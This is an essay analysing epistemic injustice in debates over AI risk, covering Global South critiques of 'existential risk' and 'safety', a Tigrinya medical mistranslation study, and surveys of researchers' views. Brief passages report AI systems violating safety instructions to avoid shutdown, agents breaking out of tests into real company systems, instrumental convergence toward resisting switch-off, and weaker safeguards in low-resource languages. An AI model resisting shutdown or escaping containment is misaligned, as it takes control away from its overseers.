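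Suppose an international panel accepts everything a Kenyan lawyer says about automated lending, then spends most of its budget testing whether models can help someone make a biological weapon. The panel has not discounted her testimony, so her complaint of epistemic injustice fails at the first of the four questions. She may still have a grievance about power. Britain may reasonably spend its taxpayers' money on the dangers that worry Britons most, but a body that claims to assess risk for the whole world needs a better reason for preferring one country's priorities. Her grievance becomes epistemic if the panel tells her that its ranking of risks, which is partly a value judgment, is a technical finding she isn't qualified to question.

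### How far the risk-concerned reply succeeds

Risk-concerned experts can answer that a catastrophe would harm everyone. Human extinction would kill a farmer in Peru as surely as an engineer in San Francisco, so it is unfair to treat work on preventing it as a rich country's hobby. This is a good answer to the suggestion that these experts care only about themselves, and it weakens the complaint of people who were outvoted, because the winning priority protects them too. But it doesn't answer the complaint of people who were never consulted. If the farmer's life is at stake, she has more reason to want a say, and experts could protect her while ignoring everything she says. Prevention may also burden some countries more than others. Limits on the export of advanced chips, for instance, are hardest on the countries that cannot make their own.

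They can also point out that a low ranking is not evidence of a low probability, so many apparent cases of disbelief are not real ones. When the South Centre says that AI is first of all a development issue, it does not say how likely a loss of control is. A forecaster who hears this and keeps his estimate at 10% has not disbelieved anyone, because nobody has offered him a competing estimate.

The same logic applies to the experts' own priorities. Apart from their reasons, the fact that many clever people in San Francisco put AI catastrophe first is not evidence that it is likely. But a ranking can contain information that a forecaster needs. A forecaster who assumes that most governments will help enforce limits on AI should revise the estimate if those governments have other priorities.

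Finally, they can say that disagreement is not prejudice. An expert might accept every fact in Orembo's article and still conclude that tests for biological weapons should come first. He would have given her uptake, meaning that he understood her, assessed her reasons and answered them, and she could not fairly ask for more.

But an expert can use this defence only if he has looked at the work he claims to disagree with. If he has never read any researchers from Africa or South Asia on AI risk, his low opinion of their work can't be a considered disagreement. He may not be prejudiced, but he doesn't know whether they are right, and his confidence should reflect that.

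## Do the terms "existential risk" and "AI safety" leave out harms that others know?

Narrow definitions of "existential risk" and "AI safety" can lead an expert to set aside much of what researchers in Nairobi and New Delhi write about AI, even after reading all of it. If "existential risk" means a threat to the whole future of humanity, it excludes a technology that ruins one region. A bad translation in a rural clinic likewise falls outside "AI safety" if that term means testing what the most powerful models can do. Critics object to both limits.

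### What Bostrom's definition admits

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorts risks by scope and severity to separate existential risks from lesser ones. Existential risks threaten early extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. Scope runs from a single person to all, or almost all, future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A risk is existential only if it is at the top of both scales. A fatal car crash is crushing but personal. Bostrom classes genocide as crushing but local, because he counts anything that affects one region or one distinct group as local.

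*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's scheme for defining existential risk in a way that excludes genocide. This reading is accurate, because the scheme does not count the loss of one people's entire future as existential if humanity's future is intact. Bostrom does not treat genocide as minor, but he holds that an existential risk is more serious than any other risk of the same probability.

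The definition covers more than extinction. Bostrom distinguishes four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches that point.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches it, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

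People who use the term "existential risk" still disagree about what it covers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects the simple definition "the extinction of the human species" because humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, and what matters is whether it dies out too early. Bostrom concedes that the last two of his classes depend on value judgments, and some critics have tried to use that concession against him.

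### Singh and Vale's argument

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the American research institute AI Now, Singh and Vale argue that people in the Global South already face dangers from AI as grave as those in the literature on superintelligence. They think that literature pays too much attention to single, sudden hazards such as an asteroid or a hostile machine. In their view, an "existentially adverse outcome" can also come from indirect social causes that add up. Whether a danger is existential depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard, just as a flood kills more people in a city without good drains. This way of thinking is now also common among researchers who study existential risk.

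Their military case concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little human involvement. They argue that countries in the North develop these weapons and use them mostly in the South. They cite a 2021 report by a UN panel of experts that such weapons had attacked retreating forces in Libya. They also mention civilian deaths going back to at least 2012, but their source for that date is a report on drones flown by human operators.

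Singh and Vale's economic case is about outsourced work. They quote a news report that chatbot use in call centres had risen from under 10% before the Covid pandemic to almost 25%, and might reach 35% by the end of 2021. They fear that workers in places like the Philippines would lose their income and have little social protection. Their environmental case covers mining for AI's supply chain and the electronic waste that richer countries send to poorer ones. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) broadly supports the environmental case, describing growing e-waste and pressure on critical minerals, with disproportionate effects in the Global South.

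These cases show that the burdens are unequal, but not that they are as large as human extinction. Singh and Vale give no estimate of how many people might die or how long the damage would last. Losing call-centre jobs is painful, but it is closer to a recession in one country, which Bostrom classes as endurable.

Singh and Vale's more interesting argument starts from Bostrom's own category of flawed realisation. They propose that it should include a future in which humanity escapes a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, but in doing so causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations. Bostrom gives them some support, because he says that a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused, would be an existential catastrophe if nobody reversed it.

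But his category requires that humanity has reached technological maturity, that the flaw is beyond repair, and that the result allows only a small part of the value that was possible. Today's harms fail the first condition, and Singh and Vale do not show that they meet the second. Whether a future meets the third depends on how one measures value. If ten billion people lived splendidly and one billion lived in permanent misery, someone who sums well-being might judge that most of the possible value had been achieved, while someone who gives priority to the worst off might call that future dismally flawed. Bostrom can't rule out the second judgment by definition, since he accepts that the category involves values.

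The two sides disagree most about timescale. Bostrom writes that when the aim is to put humanity on the best long-term path, a delay of even several million years is "brief". On that scale, a century of poisoned soil around a waste dump hardly counts. Singh and Vale are right that this is remote from the concerns of anyone who lives beside the dump, but they go too far when they describe the loss Bostrom fears as simply a lost chance to accumulate capital, because he measures it mainly in lives that people would never get to live.

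### Orembo on models and the places that use them

Orembo objects instead to the word "safety". She argues that most international work deals with model risk, the danger from what an AI system can do, such as deceive people, act on its own or help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. She says this work neglects deployment risk, the danger from using a system in a particular society. Her examples include credit scoring that quietly shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. She calls such harms "existential" because of their "slow violence", damage that builds up gradually.

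Orembo also claims that safety rules presuppose working courts, regulators with real powers, reliable electricity, jobs that leave a paper trail, and a press able to expose failures. She writes that the surrounding institutions "convert disclosure into consequences". Suppose a law requires lenders to publish a yearly report on their scoring systems. In one country, a journalist reads the report and notices that a lender rejects nearly all street traders. The regulator demands an explanation, and a rejected trader sues, using her tax records to prove her income. In another country, the lender publishes the same report, but nothing happens because the regulator has no technical staff, a lawsuit takes ten years, and the trader has no records.

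Evidence from successful projects also supports this argument. The United Nations panel describes AI screening of more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness, but only because an existing network of clinics could treat the people it identified. The argument also applies to catastrophe, although Orembo doesn't take it that far. Requiring a company to disclose that its model could help someone build a weapon protects people only if some authority can act on the disclosure.

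### When "antibiotic" becomes "insecticide"

One of Orembo's examples is a medical translation system that fails in a language nobody tested. Suppose a company checks a new model for the dangers that safety institutes look for. The model gives testers no useful help with biological weapons or hacking and does not deceive them, so it passes. A software firm then builds it into an app for hospitals. A doctor types that a patient received antibiotics through a drip, that her infection has improved and that she is going home with antibiotics to swallow. In the app's Tigrinya translation, the patient reads that the hospital put insecticide into her vein and is sending her home with more to take by mouth.

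The company and the app are imaginary, but Orembo took the mistranslation from a real case reported by the United Nations panel. The panel also reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes". Its source is *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, a 2025 study by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues.

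Researchers used Google Translate to put English medical sentences into Tigrinya and Amharic, two languages spoken in Ethiopia, with 500 sentences for each. Half came from World Health Organization material and half from a Boston hospital's discharge instructions. Two of the researchers, each a native speaker of one of the languages, rated how well each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error would be to a patient. A doctor who speaks both languages checked the ratings. Of the translations meant for individual patients, 46.6% failed to convey the meaning adequately, compared with 38.5% of those giving general health information. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, an error the raters classed as life-threatening. In Amharic, an instruction about gradually reducing a medicine ("wean down") became one about cutting off breasts.

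Nigatu and colleagues then tried having a language model rewrite the English more plainly before translation, and also tried translating through Arabic, which is related to both languages. Each method removed some errors and introduced others. Neither corrected the translation of "antibiotics", because the tool apparently had no correct Tigrinya word for them.

The study does not show everything the imaginary case describes. The researchers chose sentences to bring out a wide variety of errors, so 46.6% is not the failure rate in everyday use. They observed no harm to patients and did not test a frontier model that had passed a safety evaluation. It is still reasonable to infer that such a model could make the same mistake, since a test for weapons knowledge would not show whether it gets the Tigrinya word for "antibiotic" right.

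*Tigrinya Neural Machine Translation with Transfer Learning for Humanitarian Response* (Öktem, Plitt and Tang, 2020) reports that no commercial provider translated Tigrinya in 2020. Most research on translating the language has used fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025). *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) adds that developers often overlook languages with little commercial value, and *OpenWHO* (2025) describes a shortage of data for checking health translations in such languages. Tigrinya speakers therefore got a translation tool before anyone had made it dependable for medicine.

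The example blurs Orembo's distinction. The missing word is a defect of the model wherever it is used, but whether it hurts a patient depends on the hospital, since a nurse who speaks Tigrinya would catch the error. The United Nations panel also gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about this gap. It reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure in English might explain it in a language that its testers do not speak.

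### Which injustice, if any?

Hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's original sense is a poor fit. In Fricker's example, Carmita Wood at first had no words for what had happened to her. Orembo can name the harm, its cause and the kind of test that would reveal it, and a patient who discovered the mistake could complain in ordinary language. The trader who keeps being refused by an automated lender comes closer, because she may not know that the system exists and may blame bad luck or a grudge at the bank. But she mainly lacks a fact about the bank, which someone could tell her in a sentence.

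Contributory injustice is more promising, because it occurs when hearers refuse to use terms that a marginalized group has already developed. "Deployment risk" might be such a term. A critic would have to show that it comes from a marginalized group, that the hearers could have used it, and that they refused without good reason.

Orembo sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, and Singh and Vale were doctoral candidates at universities in Edinburgh and Leiden when they wrote their essay. None of them is among the patients or traders, but they may be putting into words an experience that patients and traders have had little chance to describe to anyone with influence.

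The evidence on refusal differs between audiences. The United Nations panel published the insecticide example before Orembo did. It also states that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone, which is very nearly her own position. The charge of refusal therefore fails against the panel. It remains open against the safety institutes. By Orembo's account, their work centres on weapons, cyberattacks, deception and autonomy, but other subjects may be missing from their agenda without anyone having refused them.

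Willful hermeneutical ignorance would require more. A good example would be if Tigrinya speakers sent the study to an institute and its staff filed it under "product quality", gave no reason and carried on as before. If the staff instead replied that health regulators are better placed to test medical translation, they would have answered on the merits. Orembo could then point out that many health regulators have no means of testing an imported model.

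Some scholars make the accusation in Fricker's vocabulary. In *From Epistemic Injustice to Epistemic Justice*, Mdhlane and Masisi (2026) argue that AI governance frameworks presented as neutral and universal reproduce epistemic injustice when applied uncritically in the Global South. They propose "epistemic sovereignty" as an alternative. Their charge covers AI governance in general, and it fits Orembo's point about courts and records well. But someone drafting a rule in Brussels may assume a working court is available because they have always lived near one. Elizabeth Anderson's shared reality bias explains that mistake at least as well as a refusal to listen does.

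### Is this only a quarrel over a word?

A researcher who studies extinction might reply that nobody disputes the harms and the critics only want a grander name for them. Such a researcher has a good reason to keep the term "existential risk" narrow. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and human history might continue for a billion years. "Existential risk" marks the difference between the two wars, and if it also covered unemployment in Manila, researchers would need a new term for what Parfit had in mind.

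The critics can answer that the word affects where money and testing go. Bostrom accompanies his definition with a rule of thumb he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He adds that one can make a moral case for treating the reduction of existential risk as strictly more important than any other global public good. A funder who agrees will almost always put existential risk ahead of harms outside the definition. Singh and Vale similarly complain that a research agenda set largely in the North steers limited funds towards questions such as when superintelligence will arrive. They borrow from the scholar Karin Kuhlemann the idea that some risks are "sexy", being sudden, technological, easy to picture and easy to assign to an academic field, none of which is true of electronic waste.

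Neither they nor Orembo estimate how much money would move if the definitions changed. A funder who cares most about future generations would probably keep that priority whatever the terms were. So for "existential risk", the critics would do better to challenge the priority people attach to the term than to broaden its meaning.

Their case is stronger with "safety" because it is an ordinary word. A health minister who hears that a model has passed its safety tests will naturally assume it is safe to use in her hospitals. If the tests covered only weapons, hacking and deception, the label has misled her, and she may not order the check that would have found the insecticide. Institutes could easily prevent this by stating which dangers and languages they tested.

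Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, thinks governments should address both existential and near-term risks instead of arguing that limited resources force a choice. That is reasonable advice for a government, but a laboratory with twenty testers still has to decide how to divide their time. Sometimes the same work addresses both risks, since testers who learn to examine a model in Tigrinya can look for bad medical advice and for failed safeguards against weapons.

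### The reverse gap

The concepts used in AI safety can also fail to reach people outside the field. Ashby compares AI to nuclear weapons, where a few people's decisions affect the entire world. Many of those who bear the risk have never heard the arguments about it, so they can't easily judge whether others should be taking it on their behalf.

The two most important ideas are loss of control and instrumental convergence. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The United Nations panel considers this a growing danger as developers let AI systems act with less supervision, and reports that some systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means. Singh and Vale mention the standard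 examples of a machine that makes paperclips and one that wins chess games. Extra computing power would help either machine, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off. So a system might resist its operators without being hostile towards them. Researchers dispute how far real systems behave like this, but someone unfamiliar with the idea can't follow the dispute.

Loss of control is a familiar concept. People already know what it means for a vehicle or an official to be out of control, and in Public First's 15-country poll many people described AI that "takes control". Instrumental convergence is less familiar, but most Californians don't know it either. As in Fricker's comparison with dental care, a gap that everyone shares may harm only some people. A Californian who doesn't know the term can still vote for the legislators who regulate the companies, while a Tigrinya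 speaker in Asmara can't, however much she understands. Her exclusion is primarily political, and the missing concept makes it harder to contest.

A future catastrophe is a poor candidate for hermeneutical injustice because no one has experienced it yet, but people already experience living under a risk that strangers have chosen for them. Someone who lacks the means to describe that experience can't consent to the risk or complain about it. If she lacks them because people like her had no part in the discussion, Fricker's concept fits her case better than it fits the case of the mistranslated prescription.

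Translation would help, but people shouldn't rely only on the tools that Nigatu and colleagues tested. Google Translate picked the wrong senses of ordinary words, translating "stool" as a piece of furniture and a patient's "discharge" as a flow of blood. Writing on AI risk also gives special senses to many ordinary words, such as "agent" and "alignment". Human translators can also mislead readers. The French *contrôle* often means an inspection, so using it for "human control" can suggest that people only check a system. For medicine, Nigatu and colleagues suggest collecting agreed translations of technical terms. Bilingual speakers could do the same for AI risk, then ask readers outside the field to explain each idea in their own words.

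AI literacy programmes have a similar problem. The United Nations panel finds that existing programmes concentrate on technical and practical skills and leave out much of the critical knowledge people need. A better course on AI catastrophe would include the skeptics' objections. If experts concerned about the risk translated only their own arguments, readers would have very little with which to test the experts' conclusion.

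Bostrom has his own reason to want people to understand the arguments. He suggests that most of the world's population would plausibly support reducing existential risk after reasonable deliberation, so even someone who thinks informed democratic deliberation should settle public policy would favour it. But he is predicting the views of billions of people who have had no such deliberation. They might well agree that humanity should survive and still reject his account of what it would mean for the future to go wrong.

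## Are skeptics of AI catastrophe dismissed unfairly?

Cremer and Kemp worked in the field of existential risk when they criticised it, and they say some colleagues tried to stop them from publishing. Both think the danger is serious and want the field to study it better, so they are not skeptics. Their experience is still relevant because a skeptic who wanted a hearing in that field would face many of the same reviewers and funders.

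### How the field received *Democratising Risk*

Cremer told the story in a post on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives much of its money to reducing existential risk. The published paper was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had sought out about half of them expecting disagreement. She says it was the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written and that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it.

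Cremer and Kemp say that many reviewers judged the arguments on their merits and improved them, while others accused them of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some insisted that the community already welcomed criticism and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field. Cremer says these people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told the pair in private that criticising the movement's central figures might cut them off from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer says she and Kemp do not know whether this fear was justified.

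All of this is their own testimony, and they name none of the reviewers. One commenter asked what "tried to prevent" meant and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined.

They also say reviewers demanded far more proof from them than the field had demanded for "differential technological development", the idea of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The field, they say, adopted that idea with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. Others could check this comparison, and it comes close to the evidence needed to support a complaint of unfair discounting, but the two cases differ in more than their conclusions. The same commenter thought the paper tried to cover too much, asserted objections without arguing for them, and never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. If the commenter is right, some of the resistance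 was a response to the paper's faults.

Several funders replied under the post. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said it pained him that people had discouraged the authors, and he offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement and of longtermism. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions. The head of a third fund said the fund was interested in paying for critiques. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

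These replies suggest that the senior scholars had exaggerated the danger. But the replies came after Cremer and Kemp had taken the risk. The commenter who had criticised the paper also argued that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others objected that people should argue against ideas, not suppress them. A scholar who read that exchange might reasonably have stayed nervous.

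Cremer's post also called for reforms, including protection for whistle-blowers and less dependence on a few wealthy donors. A later forum post, *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?*, expresses surprise that her proposals received so little public discussion, even after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The funders had welcomed her criticism, but that did not ensure the movement would assess and answer her proposals.

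Dotson's concept of testimonial smothering only partly fits this case. Cremer and Kemp did publish, though only they know what they cut from earlier drafts. The people who thanked them in private are better candidates, since some had independently reached the same conclusions but asked not to be linked to them. But smothering depends on harmful ignorance in the hearers. A scholar who keeps quiet because she expects funders to understand her perfectly and then withdraw her funding is instead responding to what Cremer calls a "chilling effect". Smothering better describes people who feared that colleagues would mistake scholarly criticism for a personal attack, as some reviewers apparently did. Dotson was also writing about oppressed groups. Junior researchers at Oxford and Cambridge may be easy to intimidate, but researchers there are not obviously an oppressed group.

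### Are skeptics uninformed?

A common explanation for skepticism is that skeptics do not know the arguments. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated how well they knew four machine learning terms and four AI safety terms, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety terms. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

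The abstract makes the respondents look less informed than they were by stating that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, plus an unknown share of the 63%.

The link between familiarity and concern is also weaker than Field's conclusion implies. Field calls the correlation strong, but it was −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated. The square of that figure is about 0.05, so familiarity with the idea accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the belief. Even some of that may come from a few safety researchers, who knew the safety terms best and were the most worried. They made up 9.3% of the sample, or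 about ten people, and most came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's study. Perhaps only seven of them answered the questions about their beliefs, since every average Field gives for those answers is a whole number of sevenths. A better test would leave safety researchers out and check whether the pattern holds among everyone else.

Skeptics would be reasoning just as poorly if they turned the argument around and said that people who fear AI don't understand how it works. The safety researchers did know some machine learning concepts, such as the Markov random field (a way of modelling how variables depend on one another), slightly less well than other respondents did. But 41% of all respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, and many of those people build AI systems for a living.

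Unfamiliarity with a field's terms is weak evidence against its critics, partly because people choose what to study. People who already fear catastrophe have more reason to read about it than people who find the idea far-fetched. People who know astrology's vocabulary are more likely to believe in it, but that does not show that astronomers reject it out of ignorance. Researchers on AI risk have much better arguments than astrologers, but a correlation between knowing a field's terms and believing its claims cannot show that.

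People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14% must have barely known it yet accepted something like the idea. And some objections need no special vocabulary. One respondent complained that a text Field had supplied simply extended a line on a graph, as if a trend could not level off. The merit of that objection doesn't depend on whether the respondent has heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", the most obscure of the four safety terms.

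Field also ran a small experiment that bears on the ignorance explanation. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth, a baseline, was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had an effect. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, a clear account of the risk should have changed more minds, but the reading took only five minutes and just 87 people reached the questions that followed it.

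Ignorance does matter when an objection has a well-known reply. About a third of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Safety researchers reply that, because of instrumental convergence, an advanced system might resist being switched off. A skeptic who doesn't know this reply hasn't refuted it, so a hearer may fairly give the objection less weight, but would have no reason to discount the same skeptic's doubts about graphs.

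Of Field's respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks from advanced AI were overstated, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% of the sample must have held both views, so some of the people who thought the risks were overstated still took them seriously.

### What worries researchers most

Skeptics can cite a much larger survey, which Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted 3,718 free-text answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Karanam calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype".

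The category of existential risk is narrow. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The three categories add up to 8.4%, which is close to the figure for misinformation, but the true share could be lower because one answer could fall into several categories. Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about controlling advanced AI than the 3% counted under existential risk, and that the coding involved subjective judgment.

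The bigger problem with the article's title is that a person's greatest worry may not be the outcome she thinks most likely, and her answer leaves out her other worries. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is 95% likely to spread serious misinformation and 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. She may well name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is nearly certain and already happening. UCL would then count her among the 96.6% who did not mention existential risk, although a 10% chance of catastrophe would alarm most governments. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may worry about it most because so much is at stake.

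AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked researchers how likely it is that advances in AI will lead to human extinction or to a comparably lasting and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the question. AI Impacts varied the wording, and the 1,321 people who saw this version in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large numbers. In their peer-reviewed report of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. More than half also thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality warranted substantial or extreme concern.

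The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures are also uncertain. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues and got a 10% response rate, about the same as Field's. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. People at the companies that build the largest models are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader complains that misunderstandings have made people underrate its method. But answers can depend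 heavily on how a question is worded. In the 2024 round, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large.

Survey results also depend on who responds. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, the mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical. Nobody knows whether people who fear catastrophe are also more willing to fill in surveys about the future of AI, but if they are, the AI Impacts figures are too high.

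In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked a group of researchers to name the main AI danger of the next ten years and to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the sample was only 103 people, who had published or contributed to work on AI. Still, the two questions gave different impressions of how seriously the group took catastrophe. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger, and 28.2% named effects on society such as concentrated power and economic upheaval. Yet more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe.

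Both sides have overstated what these surveys found. Karanam's title suggests that researchers are not concerned about extinction. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among AI Impacts' respondents was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question also covered severe disempowerment, which people could survive.

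The AI Impacts results are mixed for skeptics. Someone who puts the risk below 1% is well under the median, but 49% of the latest respondents, all of whom had published in venues that other AI researchers respect, put it below 10%. It would be false to tell a skeptic that experts have settled the matter against her.

### The forecasting record

A better reason to discount some skeptics is that AI has progressed faster than many experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that, judging by recent results on standard tests, the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. AI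 Impacts' survey respondents have also moved their predictions closer. In 2016, their date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061, 45 years away. In the latest survey it was 2042, 18 years away.

This record counts against the argument that powerful AI is too distant to matter. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. But the record covers experts in general, not skeptics specifically, and some who expected slow progress may still have feared where it would lead.

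A skeptic's bad forecast of AI progress gives hearers only a limited reason to distrust her. Suppose she gives AI that could overpower humanity a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Her overall estimate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. If recent progress persuades her hearers that the first figure should be 80%, they should raise the overall estimate to 4%, four times hers. But they have learned nothing about whether people could control such a system, so they would need another reason to reject her 5% figure.

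The best-known skeptics now rely on different claims, and the forecasting record affects those claims differently. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is among the least worried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his probability of catastrophe as below 0.01%, compared with 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he shared the Turing Award. In another Alliancy article, from September 2026, LeCun says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Their rapid progress is some evidence against this, though they could still stop short of that level. According to TVW, he also thinks that fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will come to mediate the information people receive. Faster progress doesn't refute his concern about centralized control and might make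 it more pressing.

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, doubts what current AI methods can achieve more than he doubts the danger. When OpenAI's president hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the beginning of AGI, Marcus disagreed, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). But he also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models. Listing him simply as a skeptic of AI risk would wrongly imply that he is confident AI is safe.

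The view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor is harder to test with benchmarks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that its abilities may improve quickly, but expect its effects to unfold over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think people can keep control with familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, and they would rather make society more resilient than take drastic measures against a speculative takeover. A model that suddenly solves harder mathematics problems does not contradict this view. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' systems are more relevant, because they involved failures of control.

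Someone who says that skeptics "keep getting it wrong" is treating several claims as one. Some skeptics' forecasts now look wrong, but recent progress has little bearing on the claims other skeptics have made.

### Where the discount is unfair

A complaint of testimonial injustice requires first that a speaker's word be discounted, and whether this happens to skeptics depends on the audience. For most of the two years before the autumn of 2026, according to Insider.gr, people who predict catastrophe seemed to be losing the public argument, while attention went to AI's economic effects. The American government has also preferred voluntary cooperation with AI companies to strict rules for the whole industry, so skeptics who oppose strict regulation have little basis for complaining that Washington ignores them. Skeptics have a more plausible complaint about institutions that risk-concerned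 experts run or fund, but the evidence is thin. Cremer and Kemp describe hostility to criticism of the field, not to doubts about catastrophe, and nobody seems to have shown reviewers the same skeptical argument under different names.

The second requirement is that the discount be larger than the evidence warrants. Hearers can justify giving less weight to a prediction of slow progress from someone whose earlier predictions were too slow, but a correlation of −0.23 does not justify treating skeptics as ignorant in general. Dismissing Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control because other skeptics misjudged the speed of progress is also unwarranted.

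The prejudice most likely to cause unfair dismissal is one against skeptics as such. Field observes that the online debate has begun to turn tribal, with people calling one another "doomer" or "accelerationist", a term for someone who wants AI built as fast as possible. Someone who hears "accelerationist" may stop listening to a critic who only thinks the risk is small. In Fricker's terms, this would be an incidental injustice. The cause could also be structural. If a few donors pay for most research on AI catastrophe, doubters may find it harder to get jobs in the field even if no donor dislikes them, and the remaining researchers will hear fewer doubts.

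Eminent Western skeptics can suffer prejudice because of their identity, though not because of their eminence. If a conference ignored an objection from a distinguished woman and then took it seriously from a man, that would be just as unjust as if she had won no prizes. None of the surveys asked about such treatment. Nothing suggests that anyone discounts LeCun's views because he is French. While he worked at Meta, people could attribute his views to his employer's interests, but that would be questioning his motives, not showing prejudice against his identity. That explanation also fits his views imperfectly, since he was criticising large language models while Meta was spending heavily on them.

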